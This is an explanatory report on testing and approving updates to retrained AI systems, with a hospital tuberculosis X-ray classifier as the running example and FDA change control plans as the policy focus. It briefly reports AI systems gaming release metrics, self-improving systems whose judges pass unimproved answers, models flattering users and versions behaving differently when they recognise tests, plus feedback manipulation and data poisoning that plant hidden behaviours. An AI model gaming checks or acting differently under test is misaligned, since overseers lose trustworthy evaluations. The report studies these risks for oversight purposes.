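Developers of language and image models also train on material that earlier models generated, sometimes without knowing it, because so much of it is online. Over several generations, this can cause a decline in quality called model collapse. One cause is the loss of rare cases from the training data. If a lung abnormality appears in 1 of every 1,000 X-rays, and a model generates it at that same rate, a set of 1,000 synthetic X-rays has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A model trained only on a set with no examples can't learn the abnormality or reproduce it in training data for later models.

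Model collapse is inevitable when developers train models only on synthetic data, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for normally distributed data. In that proof, the minimum expected error at first grows with the square of the number of generations.

The objection to this result is that developers can keep the real data. Several studies in the review found that collapse eases if real data accumulate from one generation to the next, and one proved that the share of real data has to stay high enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

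*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better, though it agrees that careful accumulation avoids the catastrophic outcomes. The two results are compatible because keeping real data can prevent a model from getting steadily worse without making the synthetic data harmless.

Selecting the synthetic data carefully also helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an experiment that combined 32,768 original images with 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 fresh real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images chosen from this pool by the paper's selection method outperformed both the original model and one trained on a random selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering synthetic data through a verifier can improve a model in the short term, but the result depends partly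 on the verifier's own bias. If the hospital's provider used last month's classifier as the verifier, the original loop would return.

### Manipulation through feedback

Users can also corrupt a system on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts.

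Newer attacks can be harder to notice. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how some users could exploit a language model's feedback system to plant false claims that reach all its users. It tests for repetition of those claims and for subtler effects, such as unfounded suspicion of their subjects. In *The Like Trap* (2026), AI agents acted as a recommender's users. Posts designed to win the agents' likes gradually made room for more planted posts, and most of the models tested liked planted posts more often than ordinary ones.

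Ordinary users can make a model worse without meaning to, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users tend to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, at least in the short term, users gave favourable ratings to potentially disempowering conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. A provider can block trolls, but that doesn't solve this problem, because honest ratings can also reward undesirable responses.

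### Design measures against feedback

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to deal with feedback loops but lets them choose how. The most direct way is to collect some cases that the system could not have influenced. The hospital could select 5% of its X-rays at random and have a radiologist read them carefully before seeing whether the classifier marked them. These labels could be used for both testing and training.

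The main burden is the radiologist's time, and the sample grows slowly. At 1,000 X-rays a month, a 5% sample contains 50 X-rays and, on average, one tuberculosis patient. Collecting the 29 patients needed to show that recall is above 90% would take one hospital more than two years. Ten hospitals sharing the classifier would still need about three months, which spans three versions of it. Statistical methods that combine a few reliable labels with plentiful unlabelled data, such as those in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), can reduce the number of labels needed.

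Blind reading doesn't work when the prediction affects treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A health system could instead choose at random which hospitals use the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive, sometimes unethical, and slow enough for the model to become outdated. Adam and colleagues (2020) doubted that clinics would accept randomised decisions for individual patients, since similar patients might get different recommendations.

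Providers can also record where each training case came from, including which version processed it, whether the radiologist saw the result and what treatment followed. They can then leave out the cases most likely to be contaminated. In the 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, the best method was to drop every new case the model had predicted as positive, which worked better than trying to identify the false labels. But this discards many correctly labeled cases of the condition the model is supposed to predict. Tracking origins is less useful for text from the web because developers often can't tell who or what wrote it.

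Limits on any one user's influence, such as a cap on how many of a person's ratings count, make it harder for a small group to steer a system. They also discard some useful feedback from frequent users and require the provider to keep track of who its users are. A determined attacker can get around them by opening many accounts. Limiting each source's share of the data may not be enough either, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model regardless of dataset size. Caps also do not stop a system from learning to flatter users if most of them sincerely prefer flattery.

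Keeping the original data slows error amplification and model collapse, and protects against forgetting. But the provider then has to store sensitive patient records for years, which privacy rules or contracts may not allow. The protection also weakens as new cases accumulate. If the classifier started with 12,000 X-rays and gains 1,000 a month, the original data make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after three. The provider could give the original cases extra weight to compensate, but that would fit the classifier to patients and scanners that the hospital no longer has.

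## What happens when a changing system is tested repeatedly against one threshold

Even with good data, a provider that retrains its classifier every month has to decide each time whether the new version is fit for release. It could run the same test every month and release any version that meets the threshold, but the classifier can still get worse over the years even if every test is sound. This can happen for several reasons, which need different remedies.

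### Small risks that add up

Suppose a harmful version, meaning one that really falls short of the threshold, has only a 5% chance of passing the hospital's test by luck. If the provider submits 20 harmful versions, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the general formula. If each of *G* harmful updates passes with probability η, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ, which approaches 1 as *G* grows.

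Only harmful versions count towards this total. If 4 of the 20 are harmful, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. Frequent releases can make this chance high even when few updates are harmful. A provider that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor can, produces about 1,750 a year. If 1% of them are harmful, the chance that at least one passes within the year is about 60%.

The statistical remedy is an error budget, in which the regulator or provider limits the total chance that any harmful version will ever pass, say to 5%, and divides it among the tests. If 20 updates are planned and the budget is split equally, each test gets 0.25%. If the number of updates is unlimited, the shares must shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds the total. Sun and colleagues give update number *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². With a 5% budget, the first update gets about 3%,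 the second 0.76% and the twelfth 0.02%.

A smaller share requires more evidence. To show that the classifier makes serious errors on fewer than 1 in 1,000 X-rays, the first update would need about 3,500 cases without a serious error, the twelfth about 8,500, and the sixtieth, after five years, about 11,700. The number grows slowly, but the hospital sees too few patients in a month even for the first test.

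Sun and colleagues avoided the shortage of test cases by simulating them. They studied AI agents that analyse data, including one that decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. They could generate any number of studies in which the two products differ, so they tested every proposed version on new ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the team repeated the process 20 times. When they released every update, the rate at which the agent wrongly declared two products equivalent rose as high as 9.8%, against a target of 5%. With the error budget, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the agent finished with 82% of the power (the ability to recognise products that really are equivalent) that an ideal choice of updates would have given it.

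The hospital can't do this unless someone can simulate tuberculosis patients convincingly. An error budget also limits only how often a bad version passes, not how bad that version is. A version that falls just short of the threshold uses up the same allowance as one that misses half of all cases.

### Creeping decline

Recall can also fall steadily even when every test result is correct. Providers often test for non-inferiority, which means showing that the new version is at most a stated margin worse than the old one. Some margin is reasonable, since no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. But if each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, recall can fall from 92% to 82% over ten approvals.

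Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If drug B is nearly as good as drug A, and drug C nearly as good as B, then C may lack much of A's benefit. *A victim of its own progress* warns of this risk for migraine drugs, where several similar products already compete. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software, because developers can change it quickly and easily.

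They simulated a diagnostic classifier under several approval policies. The margin was five points for both sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the classifier correctly leaves unmarked). In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one version to the next. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

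| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, performance fell by about seven points over roughly nine updates when each version was compared with its predecessor. Using the original version as a fixed baseline prevented most of that loss. But the second simulation shows that once a classifier has improved well beyond the original, it can lose most of that gain without failing a test.

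The last policy did well in both cases. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and it limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. As old tests drop out of the window, their share of the 0.2 becomes available again. Otherwise, the policy would eventually have too little left to approve anything. However, the policy delays improvements. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this policy and 79.0% under a policy that approved everything.

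Some recent schemes require a minimum score and also compare each new version with an earlier one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of automatic release rules in *AEGIS* and tried them on a model that predicts sepsis. One retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, which was above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the first version. The rules allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so the version went to clinicians for review. The team had mixed in another hospital's data to provoke such a drop, so the result shows that the rule works as intended but not how often it would be needed.

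For a brain tumour model, the same team required each new version to score at least as well as the last one released. The seventh version scored 0.742. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, so the team rejected all five, even though they were above the minimum of 0.676. This rule prevents decline, but if the 0.742 was partly luck, it also blocks updates that are just as good as the seventh version.

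The wording of a comparison matters as much as the baseline. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that in China, a manufacturer that retrains a medical device on new data needs a new submission if performance differs statistically significantly from the last registration. The baseline stays fixed between registrations, which is better than comparing each version with its predecessor. But small tests rarely find significant differences. With 100 tuberculosis patients in each test, a fall in recall from 92% to 84% would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A non-inferiority test instead requires the provider to show that any decline is small.

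The makers of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, tested an update against both kinds of baseline. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and be non-inferior to the previous version in patient subgroups.

No choice of baseline works well when conditions keep changing. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the better of two versions could later become the worse one. Because bad versions looked good when tested, their careful policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while never updating would have given 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes more generally that such policies control errors only if the data follow one distribution throughout.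 A provider can at least keep the original version and run it on this month's X-rays, so that both scores come from the same patients and scanners. That makes the comparison fair for this month, but it can't show which version will do better next year.

### Reusing the test set

Using one test set for every version saves money, but each result reveals a little about the answers. For example, a program could label a test set of 1,000 X-rays at random, half of them from sick patients, and receive an accuracy score. If it did this 1,000 times, with new random labels each time, about half of the attempts would score above 50% by luck. If it then labeled each X-ray by a majority vote of those attempts, it would be right on about 71% of the test set. On new patients, it would still be right only half the time.

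Honest engineers do something similar whenever they keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest. Telling them only whether a version passed slows the leak of information about the test cases but doesn't stop it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to exploit a set of 100 cases by testing 50 changes on it, learning only whether each one passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so no change could improve it. Testing each change separately at a 10% error level let through at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's ranking score had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

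Computer scientists have designed several ways to ration the information. One is the reusable holdout, developed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm for it called Thresholdout. If a classifier does about as well on the test set as on its training data, the provider gets back only the training score, which it already knew. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, the provider gets the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the algorithm stops returning scores. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set.

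*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solved the narrower problem of keeping a machine learning competition's public ranking accurate. Its algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. If the step is one percentage point and the best error rate so far is 8%, a version with an error rate of 7.4% is still reported as 8%, and one with 6.8% is reported as 7%. The reported score can change only about 100 times, however many versions someone submits, so it can't reveal much about the test set.

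The worst-case error of the Ladder is proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test cases. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this error by about a quarter. If the organiser publishes every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of *k*, so the same increase in submissions makes it ten times as large. The Ladder's drawback is that halving its error takes about eight times as many test cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test cases needed is proportional to the number of accounts a participant holds. A regulator would therefore have to count submissions across all of a provider's products and subsidiaries.

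Methods of this sort often need more test data than a hospital has. In 2022, Feng and colleagues looked for methods that need less. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail", each new version can depend on the test data only through the record of earlier results. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible tests across all such records, and dividing the allowed error rate equally among them would make each test too strict for most good updates to pass. Their methods transfer a successful test's share of the error rate to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 updates, equal division approved two updates on average, while the best new method approved 5.5. The best method requires the developer to write down in advance how it expects to update the model.

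*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar budget to AI systems that modify themselves. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the team tested them all on the same 2,000 cases. Up to 20.7% of the changes that some existing methods accepted brought no improvement, while every change the new method accepted brought one. But the bad changes did little damage. Accepting the best-scoring change in each round improved the classifier by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for the new method, and the reused test set overstated the simpler method's gain by only 0.43 points.

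Evidence from public benchmarks also suggests that reusing a test set usually does little harm. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for nearly a decade. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested published models on newly gathered images and found that tuning on the old test set had not led to overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that accuracy fell on new images, and attributes the drops to the images being slightly harder. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, even though their designers had had more time to adapt to the old test sets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that the best way to do well on the new tests was apparently to keep improving on the old ones.

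In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants saw their score on one part of the test data each time they submitted, but their scores on another, hidden part decided the winner. Any overfitting typically inflated accuracy on the public part by less than one percentage point. Among the few exceptions, one competition had a public test set of only 90 cases, another drew all its data from seven people, and a third had not split its data randomly.

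The hospital looks more like the exceptions, because its recall on a test set of 1,000 X-rays is calculated from about 20 patients. Kaggle entrants also had a reason not to fit the visible scores too closely, since the hidden scores decided the prize, but a provider whose certificate depends on the reused test set has no such reason. Reuse seems acceptable for a large test set but risky for a small one.

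Fresh test data stop the leak completely, but lucky passes still accumulate. The fresh data also carry over any errors that the classifier has already introduced into the hospital's records.

### What the metric leaves out

A robustness metric covers only the perturbations and patients chosen for the test, and an average can hide large changes within them. Suppose a test set contains 900 adults and 100 children with tuberculosis. The old version of a model detects the disease in 828 adults and 90 children, and the new version detects it in 846 adults and 72 children. Both versions have an overall recall of 91.8%, but recall among children falls from 90% to 72%.

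The fix is to report results for each group and apply the threshold to the worst one. A harmful version is no more likely to get through, because it has to pass in every group, but a good version is more likely to fail. If a good version has a 95% chance of passing in each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it passes in all ten only about 60% of the time. Each group also needs its own 29 patients with the disease to show that recall is above 90%. Ten groups need 290, which is more than a single hospital can provide in a year.

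Someone must also decide how large a gap is acceptable. In the sepsis trial of AEGIS, sensitivity differed by up to 12 points between patients of different ages or sexes, but the gaps didn't change any release decision. Worst-group reporting can't cover groups that nobody recorded. Afdideh and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison training data to harm one group of patients while overall performance stayed the same.

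Gaps in the list of test conditions cause similar trouble. In the drug-analysis experiment, Sun and colleagues compared their method with a fixed benchmark of simulated studies. In 20% of runs, a version passed the benchmark even though its rate of false declarations was above the 5% limit, because the damage occurred in situations missing from the benchmark. For a second agent, which decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app, every version over the limit failed the fixed benchmark. A fixed benchmark may therefore be adequate, but the provider can't tell from the benchmark's own results.

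One remedy is to draw new test conditions at random after the provider has frozen the version. When Sun and colleagues did this, they rejected twelve updates that raised the error rate for study sizes missing from the original list. Four of those updates did not change the analysis for the listed sizes, so testing on the original list could not have found the fault. Random draws still cover only the kinds of condition that someone has thought of. In the main experiment, approved versions exceeded the limit in up to 24 of 690 further scenarios. The excess was small (the highest rate was 5.8%) and occurred only when patients dropped out of a study for reasons connected with their response to the drug.

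Adversarial robustness is the hardest case, because attackers look for whatever the test leaves out. A stored set of attack images measures resistance only to attacks already computed, often against an older version. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set fail against attackers who study them and adapt. Each version therefore needs new attacks designed against it, with a stated limit on the attacker's time and access. A pass shows only that these testers could not make that version fail within that limit.

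### Optimising for the score

Wider coverage doesn't help if the score is a poor measure of what the hospital wants, which is for radiologists to see the most likely cases first. Suppose the standard requires a recall of 90%, and the current version marks 60 of 1,000 patients, including 17 of the 20 who are sick. Its recall is 85%, so it fails. The provider could build a better network, or lower the cut-off for marking an X-ray until the classifier marks 500 patients, including 19 of the sick ones. Recall is then 95%, and the version will pass on fresh data every month. But the radiologists now have half of all X-rays in their priority pile.

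A score usually depends partly on the quality that matters and partly on other things. While real improvements are easy to find, changes that raise the score mostly raise the quality too. When those improvements run out, the easiest way to raise the score further is often through the other things, and the score becomes a worse measure of the quality. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law.

The shopping-app agent is an extreme example. Under one of the rules that Sun and colleagues tested, the provider accepted any update that demonstrably made the agent better at recognising useful features. An update could pass this rule by making the agent launch nearly everything, since it would then seldom miss a useful feature. In the worst run, the agent's rate of launching useless features reached 81.7%.

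*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) collects subtler cases from research on self-improving AI. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for.

One fix is to add a metric for the opposite error, such as a limit on how many X-rays the classifier may mark. Another is an audit, a measurement that isn't used to choose or tune versions. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 60% tested them on tasks unused for selection. The grader should be independent too, because new tasks won't expose an AI judge's mistakes if the same kind of judge scores both development and audit.

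Neither audits nor extra metrics permanently prevent gaming. Once release depends on passing an audit, the provider learns from each failure and starts optimizing for the audit too. Extra metrics leave less room for gaming, but each one can also be easier to satisfy than the need it is meant to measure.

Providers can game an approval rule as well as a score. A regulator might require that no more than a tenth of approved updates be bad. A provider with one bad update among five could meet that requirement by switching back and forth between two equally good versions 15 times, which would bring the share down to one in twenty. Feng and colleagues anticipated this when they designed a policy that tolerates occasional bad approvals. The policy's allowance for bad approvals grows only when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so switching between equivalent versions does not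 increase it.

All of these statistical methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Sun and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantee, noting that a version could copy a trustworthy method's decisions on every stored test case and give the wrong answer on everything else. New test cases would expose a version that had memorised the old ones, but they would not expose a version that could tell simulated studies from real ones.

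## Changes approved in advance

A provider is less able to game an approval rule if someone else approves the baseline, the margin and the test data before the first update. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A company applying to sell a device can describe the changes it expects to make later and how it will test each one. FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

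Without a plan, a company must apply again before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Plans cover only changes of this kind, since companies can generally make smaller changes without a new application.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), gives the details. The guidance is not binding, and plans are optional. But a company that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

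### The three parts of a plan

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts as interlocking. The description of modifications lists the changes and the performance the company expects after each. FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The company also has to state how often it will update the device, whether the updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same version.

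The modification protocol explains how the company will make each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The company explains where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how it will keep test cases away from its engineers. FDA generally wants test cases from several sites that supplied no training data.
- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and the events that trigger retraining, such as a measured drift in the data.
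- **Evaluation.** The company sets its metrics, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Release.** The company describes how the update will reach users, what it will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. In the hospital, adding a new scanner model and retraining for children might each look harmless but could cause problems together, because the provider may have hardly any children's X-rays from the new scanner.

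Comparing each version with the original helps prevent bio-creep over successive updates. American law has a similar rule for comparisons between companies' devices. Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under an approved plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version from before those changes.

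That protection ends once FDA clears the changed version in a later application, and other companies can then use that version for comparison. FDA considers the device's current performance in such an application but doesn't intend to re-examine whether the changes made under the plan were adequate.

### Which changes qualify

FDA names three types of change that may suit a plan. A company can improve measured performance by retraining on more data of the same kind. It can add sources of input, such as new scanner models. It can also make certain changes to the device's use, such as adapting it to a group of patients within the population FDA has approved. Each change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device must keep its intended use.

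One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital's classifier. The software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the company to retrain the software until it reaches a stated sensitivity, and to add more X-ray machines. The company then uses the same images to train the software to detect collapsed lungs. Although the new function is as accurate as the old one, the company still needs to submit a new application because the plan didn't include detecting collapsed lungs.

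In another example, a company retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict a crisis. The company can't advertise this ability under its plan, which has no method for testing predictions.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company changes its methods. In an FDA example, a company planned to retrain its ventilator-setting recommendation software for patients with a particular condition. The company then had to use a different reference standard (the method that establishes the right answer for each test case) from the one in its protocol, so it needed a new application.

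### Failed tests, automatic updates and local versions

If a version fails its criteria and the company can't resolve the problem, the company must record the failure and not release that change. The company may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which is reasonable when, say, a technician mislabelled some test images. But companies have little reason to investigate a pass as thoroughly as a failure, and a second attempt on fresh cases nearly doubles a harmful version's chance of passing by luck.

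The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous learning, case by case, weighing the benefits and risks of each device. It suggests that companies limit how far automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss such plans with its staff before applying.

Companies can also propose local versions if they explain which site conditions justify a change. The ventilator software, for example, could adapt to each hospital's patients. Local versions are hard to test because each is a separate model. A hospital that sees 20 tuberculosis cases a month would need every case from six months to test a local X-ray classifier on 120 patients.

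### A plan for the hospital's classifier

Suppose the provider and ten hospitals agree on the following plan. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining the existing network on new chest X-rays, and adding scanner models |
| Changes that need a new application | Detecting other diseases, working without a radiologist, or using a different network design |
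| Training data | Six hospitals supply new cases and record whether the radiologist had seen the classifier's result. The provider keeps all the original data |
| Test data | The other four hospitals supply only test cases. Radiologists there read a random quarter of X-rays before seeing the classifier's result. The provider uses each case in one test only |
| Baseline | The original version and the version in use both run on the same test cases as the new one |
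| Limits | Of 120 patients with tuberculosis, the new version may miss at most 11. It may find at most 3 fewer than either older version, and may mark at most 8% of all X-rays |
| New scanners | Images go straight to the radiologist until the classifier, running unseen, has found the first 19 tuberculosis patients X-rayed on that scanner. If it misses one, the scanner stays off the list |
| Stopping rule | The provider doesn't release a version that fails. After two failures in a row, or four tests in all, it needs a new authorisation |

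The four test hospitals together see about 4,000 patients a month, so a quarter of each month's X-rays includes about 20 patients with tuberculosis. Collecting 120 cases takes six months, so the provider releases updates twice a year instead of monthly.

If a version meets the limit of 11 missed patients, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that its recall is above 85%. A version with a true recall of 85% has about a 4% chance of meeting the limit. If the provider tested four such versions, the chance that at least one would meet the limit is about 16%, so the plan expires after four tests.

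With only 120 patients, a floor of 90% would be hard to meet, even for a classifier that started at 92%. To show that recall is above 90%, the new version could miss no more than 6 of the patients. A version exactly as good as the original would have only about a 15% chance of meeting that limit, compared with 75% for the 85% floor. With so few patients, the provider has to accept a lower floor, wait longer between updates, or find more hospitals.

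The rule for new scanners sets the same minimum. If the classifier finds all 19 patients, the result supports a recall above 85% on that scanner's images. One hospital could collect enough cases in about a month.

### From a proposal to a few dozen devices

American regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, an early commentary, considered this a minor problem for models that companies retrain occasionally but a major one for models that learn in real time.

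In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed approving changes in advance. A company would specify its future changes in one document and its methods in another, called an algorithm change protocol. In December 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve such plans for any medical device. FDA published draft guidance for AI in April 2023. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final version differed little in substance, though FDA widened its scope from machine learning to all AI.

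The Fibresolve update mentioned in the previous section followed a plan of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that FDA had authorised the plan with the original device, and that the developers divided their data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

Few companies have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

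*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 37 AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 34 of them in radiology. It found mismatches between FDA's database and its device summaries for 9 of those 34, which may partly explain why the two totals differ. Most of the planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm.

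Use of plans may be growing, since 22 of the 34 radiology devices that have one were cleared by FDA in 2025. But almost all AI devices on the American market still lack a plan. Afdideh and colleagues report more than 1,500 authorised devices as of June 2026 and describe marketed devices as generally locked.

Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main barrier, because companies with varying levels of experience had obtained plans. Some companies may not expect to make significant changes often enough to justify the work.

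### Europe and the United Kingdom

The exemption for planned changes in Article 43 of the EU AI Act depends on the provider's documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. One assessor might accept "monthly retraining on new X-rays" while another finds it too vague. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model available.

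The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. In the United States, FDA reviews every plan. Under the Act, an independent assessor called a notified body would examine the documentation for the hospital's classifier. But the Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own systems, so they can list future changes and approve them without outside review.

A medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may count as a significant change and require another assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that manufacturers often keep their models static because of the resulting cost and paperwork. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to that regulation, and legislators were still debating the proposal in August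 2026.

If it passes, providers would have similar exemptions under both laws. But the two laws define the relevant changes differently, so an update could be exempt from a new assessment under one law and not the other. Freyer and colleagues ask for guidance on how to implement the plans and on when a change outside a plan should lead to reassessment.

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published five guiding principles for change plans. Under these principles, a plan should, among other things, contain clearly defined changes that the company can verify. A company could use the principles to write a plan for all three countries, but they don't themselves exempt any change from review.

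### Criticisms and limits

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to go further and exempt some radiology software from review before sale. FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA argued a company with one cleared device may not be proficient in the processes used to develop it, and suggested using change plans to achieve some of the petition's aims. In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai credited FDA with using such plans to adapt to AI. FDA's caution about relying on a company's past success seems justified, since a few harmless updates are weak evidence that the next one will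 be harmless.

A change plan relies less on reputation, but every update still depends on a metric. FDA's guidance sets no general pass mark, so the company proposes its own and FDA reviews it. The company later runs the tests and keeps the results without sending them to FDA before release. Agreeing on the pass mark in advance makes it harder to move after a disappointing result, but doesn't correct a badly chosen metric.

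The hospital's plan has such a fault. Its limits apply to all patients together, so they could hide a drop in recall among children. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies which high-risk groups they will test separately, so a careful reviewer would probably notice the omission. If nobody noticed, the provider could legally release a version with lower recall among children.

Outsiders have little chance of finding such faults. The radiology review gave public summaries of plans an average score of five on an eight-point scale. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain this information, since FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets, but a hospital choosing between two products can't compare them on these points. The review recommends making standardised reporting a condition of authorisation.

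A plan also permits updates without requiring them. FDA doesn't consider a company in violation if it never makes the changes it listed. The hospital's provider could obtain a plan, sell the classifier and leave it unchanged while its recall declined. Afdideh and colleagues add that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline, because such decline isn't a reportable event.

Freyer and colleagues support the plans but object that they cover only changes a company can anticipate when it applies, and companies often can't anticipate the changes an innovative device will need. They add that in the United States a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. If a new lung disease that looked like tuberculosis reached the hospital, the existing plan would limit how far the provider could retrain the classifier to tell the two apart. Adding the new disease as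 a diagnosis would require another application, even though the hospital would need the update quickly.

The difficulty is greater for general-purpose models. The classifier has one task, so its provider can test every version on that task. A language model might get better at summarising medical records but worse at calculating drug doses, and it has no single intended use that determines which matters more. A plan that protected everything people use the model for would be too long to be practical.

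FDA staff confirmed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that FDA had authorised a generative AI device, so there was little experience to draw on.

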